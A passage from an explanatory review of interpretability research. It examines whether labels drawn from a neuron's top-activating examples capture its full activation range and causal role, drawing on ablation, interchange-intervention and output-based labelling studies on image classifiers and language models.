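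The same paper contains a closer comparison, based on automatic scores. A 2023 method by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divides a neuron's range into five bands and produces a separate label for each. It scored 0.151 and 0.057 on the two classifiers, compared with 0.140 and 0.047 for an older method that produces the same kind of label for only the highest activations. Covering the whole range improved the scores slightly, and the combined label was five times as long. Both methods used a list of concepts that lacked many of the animal species these classifiers recognize, which may have limited the gain.

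The number of concepts in a label made a larger difference. One version of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 on the first classifier when limited to one concept per neuron, and 0.29 when allowed several, about four on average. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a label with one concept can't describe them all, however well the researcher samples the range of activations.

For language models, *Circuit Insights* describes CircuitLens, a method that samples from the whole range of activations. It labels the features of transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but are trained to imitate what an MLP layer computes. CircuitLens sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins and draws 100 examples, giving each activation in a bin of n a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin with 10,000 activations has only about twice the total weight of a bin with 10. If A and B from the worked example fell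 into separate bins, about a third of the sample would be A and the rest B, so a labeler would see plenty of both. CircuitLens also hides irrelevant tokens from the labeling model and groups examples by what caused the activation, so a better label would not by itself show that the sampling had helped.

*Circuit Insights* considers top examples especially suitable for MLP neurons because these neurons' activations are often noisy, and it samples the full range of activations only for features meant to be monosemantic. Using only top examples makes neurons easier to label, but it leaves out the weaker activations, where a label is most likely to fail.

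Finding examples that activate a feature even more strongly doesn't seem to help describe it. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that matches a given direction in another model's residual stream as closely as possible. With eight texts per feature, it activated 89% of the autoencoder features they tested, and for 30% it exceeded the highest activation they had found in a corpus. Yet a labeling model described the features less well from these texts than from corpus passages. The generated texts were also less varied, which may have made it harder to see everything a feature responds to.

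## What interventions show about causal role

Even a complete record of a neuron's activations shows only which inputs activate it, not what later layers do with its output. Two neurons with the same input vector would have identical top examples, but they could have opposite effects if their output vectors pointed in opposite directions. To learn a neuron's causal role, researchers have to examine its output vector or change its activation and observe the effect.

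### Ways of measuring an effect

Logit attribution needs only the model's weights. If W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, then, leaving aside a normalization step:

- direct effect on the logits ≈ activation × (W_U · w_out)

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. This calculation can mislead even in a one-layer model, where there are no later layers to consider. Bricken and colleagues noted in 2023 that the effect may be negligible at the activations that actually occur, or that the unit may fire only where other units already make those tokens very unlikely.

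Ablation sets a neuron's activation to a fixed value to test whether the model depends on the neuron. An interchange intervention replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on a different input, to test whether the neuron carries a particular piece of information. For example, if a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001.

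The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on ordinary inputs and 3 when its property is present. When the property is present, setting the activation to zero removes 3 × w_out, most of which is a constant that later layers always receive. Setting it to its mean removes only about 1 × w_out, the part that distinguishes one input from another. Researchers can also use the activation from a randomly chosen input (resample ablation) or an optimized constant, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations.

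Setting a neuron to an unnatural value can make it look more important than it is. Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is, because other parts of the network can compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this behavior, known as self-repair. A small change in output after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the neuron was doing little beforehand.

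### How much of the effect the top examples carry

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated every channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. A channel applies the same detector at every position in an image, and they treated its average over all positions as a neuron's activation. They set each channel to zero and measured how the model's accuracy and loss (its prediction error) changed on 50,000 images:

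- impact on an image = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2
- Top Impact(β) = (sum of |impact| over the fraction β of images with the highest activations) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

Each change is the value with the neuron minus the value without it, as a share of the model's total accuracy or loss, so a positive impact means that the neuron helps. Top Impact uses absolute values, so harmful effects count too. If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. These are the averages over all channels, with the effect per image worked out from them:

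| Images with the highest activations | Share of all images | Share of total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

One labeling method that Oikarinen and Weng examined uses the top 15 images. Each of these contributes about 8.6 times as much to the neuron's effect as an average image, but together they account for less than 1% of it. Their share is larger in later layers, rising from 0.054% in the first layer to 0.319% in the last group of layers.

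These 2024 figures may understate the importance of strong activations. Because Oikarinen and Weng set channels to zero, part of the effect on ordinary images may come from removing a constant that later layers depend on. Taking absolute values also makes many tiny changes in loss, some helpful and some harmful, add up instead of canceling out. But the top 15 images' share of the effect would have to be hundreds of times larger to make up most of it.

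The other images might contain weaker instances of whatever a label from top examples describes, so the figures don't show that the label is wrong about them. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers comes close to this, since it responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different strengths. Neuron 136, however, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Labeling methods that looked only at top activations missed the dog-like animals.

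Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is a linear explanation, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

- predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ × P(concept 2 | image) + …

A linear explanation predicts a neuron's activation from a weighted sum of concepts. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations over their whole range, then searches for a short list of concepts that predicts nearly as well. The causal test replaces the neuron's real activation with the predicted one and measures how much the loss changes. A score of 1 means the replacement made no difference, and 0 means it was no better than using the neuron's mean. The best linear explanations averaged 0.073, and labels from earlier methods averaged at most 0.022. Even the better labels therefore reproduced little of these neurons' effect on the loss, although their predictions had a correlation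 of 0.38 with the real activations.

### Effect per input and total effect

The Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 is a case where the label matches the feature's effects. Logit attribution shows that it mainly promotes Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them. Ablating it worsened the model's predictions of Arabic text, both where the feature had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Its effects were larger where its activation was higher. The researchers also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model generated text that fit the label.

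This is causal evidence that the label holds beyond the strongest activations. But half-strength activations are still stronger than the weakest ones, where the label fits least well. Bricken and colleagues also chose the feature because a program could check it easily, and their model has only one layer, so no later layers can transform the feature's effect.

The ResNet-50 result is consistent with the finding that larger activations have larger effects, because the total effect also depends on the number of inputs. If the average effect across the 50,000 images is one unit, the top 15 images contribute 129 units, or 8.6 each. The 45,000 images outside the top 10% contribute only 0.76 each, but there are 3,000 times as many of them, so their total is about 34,290 units.

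The Arabic feature is inactive on almost all text, and most of its firings are on Arabic, so the two measures support the same label. A ResNet channel's average activation over an image is probably above zero for most images, so a much larger share of its effect falls outside the top examples. Top examples are therefore more informative about the causal role of a unit that rarely fires, provided its weak and strong firings have the same cause.

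### Testing labels on GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with OpenAI scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model write sentences containing things that fit the label, and searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron.

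One test treated each label as a prediction of when its neuron fires. Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fit the label (the neuron's sensitivity). Recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the cases in which the neuron fired fit the label (the neuron's specificity). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. For instance, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Any activation above zero counted as firing, so some of these errors may come from weak activations that have little effect on the output.

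Huang and colleagues also explained how a label can be half wrong and still score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Only the five random excerpts in OpenAI's mixture could expose the mistake. If a fraction p of the corpus contains "2001", then:

- chance of including at least one "2001" = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appeared in one excerpt per thousand, the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 labels, the F1 score and OpenAI's score were almost uncorrelated (−0.1), but all of these labels had high OpenAI scores, which would weaken any correlation.

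For the causal test, they grouped neurons with similar labels, such as those about numbers or places, and chose tasks that depend on the concept, such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital. They then carried out interchange interventions on growing shares of a layer's neurons, chosen at random, by their labels, or by how well their activations matched the relevant tokens in the test inputs. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones, but for numbers they changed it more often. Neurons chosen by their match with the tokens changed the answer much more often on every task.

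This comparison favors the token method, which used activations on the test inputs themselves. But it also shows that activations can help researchers find neurons with a causal role if they look at both where a neuron fires and where it doesn't, and top examples leave out the inputs where it doesn't fire.

No intervention on a single neuron changed the answer in these 2023 experiments. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% was still hundreds of neurons. An accurately labeled neuron could therefore contribute to the answer and still fail this test because its effect was too small to change the answer by itself.

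### Labels based on outputs

If top examples can't reveal how a neuron affects the output, researchers can label it from the output instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from top examples with two output-based alternatives. VocabProj gives a labeling model the tokens that logit attribution ranks highest and lowest. TokenChange, unlike VocabProj, intervenes on the model. It amplifies the unit on 32 random passages and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

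They tested how well each label described what activates the unit and how the unit affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. In the output test, they amplified the unit while its model generated text, did the same for two random units, and asked another language model which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

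Labels from top examples did better on the input test, while labels from the output methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of labels from top examples passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests, but the best methods still reached only 45–50% on the output test for units in MLP layers, compared with about 66% for features in the residual stream.

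These results bear on Nanda's question about how often examples and logit attribution agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 autoencoder features:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The output label is more general | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. The two labels together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The sample included only labels that passed both tests, so agreement across all features may well be lower than 41%.

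Output labels can also help find inputs that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts based on the tokens they affected. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. But the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and most successes came from a single token after the start-of-text marker, so the model may not often receive such inputs.

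Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored labels on four properties. Clarity is whether text written from the label activates the unit more than ordinary text does, and responsiveness is whether natural text containing the concept does so. Purity is whether the strong activations are exclusive to the concept. What they call faithfulness is whether changing the activation makes the model produce more text about the concept:

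- faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. If changing the unit raises the share from 10% to 28%, the score is 0.2.

For neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2b, labels based on strongly activating text scored 0.67 on clarity and 0.61 on purity but only 0.01 on faithfulness. With 50 example texts instead of 5, the labels described the inputs better (clarity rose from 0.63 to 0.69) but were no better as guides to the output (faithfulness stayed at 0.01).

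Autoencoder features scored about 0.17 on faithfulness, but the comparison with neurons is uneven. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation by various factors, so an activation near zero stayed near zero, but they scaled each feature from its highest observed value. The score also doesn't capture neurons that suppress a concept. In a separate comparison on autoencoder features, labels based on logit attribution were more faithful than labels from top examples (0.29 compared with 0.21) but less clear (0.38 compared with 0.57).

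### Intervening on part of the range

If a neuron has different functions at different strengths, changing only some of its activations should affect one function more than the others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this with a method called NeuronLens. Their neurons are entries of a layer's hidden-state vector, not MLP neurons. For each concept, they found a neuron's mean activation and standard deviation on examples of it, and set the activation to zero only when it fell within 2.5 standard deviations of that mean. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. On a task with four news topics, they tried to make the model fail on one topic and spare the other three:

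| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy lost on the target topic | Accuracy lost on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All | 87 points | 16 points |
| GPT-2 | Target topic's range | 85 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | 93 points | 66 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Target topic's range | 94 points | 48 points |

Zeroing only the activation range did almost as much damage to the chosen topic as zeroing whole neurons, and less to other topics. When Haider and colleagues zeroed whole neurons, Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to 12.8. When they zeroed only the range, it rose to 8.0. This supports the idea that activation strength matters to a neuron's causal role. But targeting a range also changes fewer activations, which would reduce side effects even if the range had no special meaning. The 48-point loss on other topics shows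 that the ranges in Llama overlap considerably.

Haider and colleagues also replaced activations with a mean value instead of zero. Doing this for whole neurons raised perplexity by 7.4–8.8, more than zeroing did, so using the mean is not always less disruptive. Replacing only the activations within a range raised perplexity by less than 0.7.

### Adding interventions to the examples

Interventions can also clarify which property of the top examples a feature represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied autoencoder features in two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They strengthened or weakened a feature, then decoded the altered representation back into an image. One feature's top images showed birds with pale tails, but the tails were also prominent and some of the birds were in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which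 suggested that the feature represents color.

To measure the benefit, they gave a language model different evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. These are the results for DINOv3 on a dataset of North American birds, where guessing would score 50%:

| Evidence about the feature | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Written label from top images | 62.8% |
| Top images | 66.3% |
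| Top images and interventions | 68.2% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 74.8% |

Adding interventions to the top and low-activation images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model. On the bird images, however, the low-activation images helped more than the interventions did, and low-activation images are much easier to collect. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered images back into the vision model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Their test measures how well the evidence predicts a feature's activation, so it doesn't show how the feature affects the vision model's own predictions.
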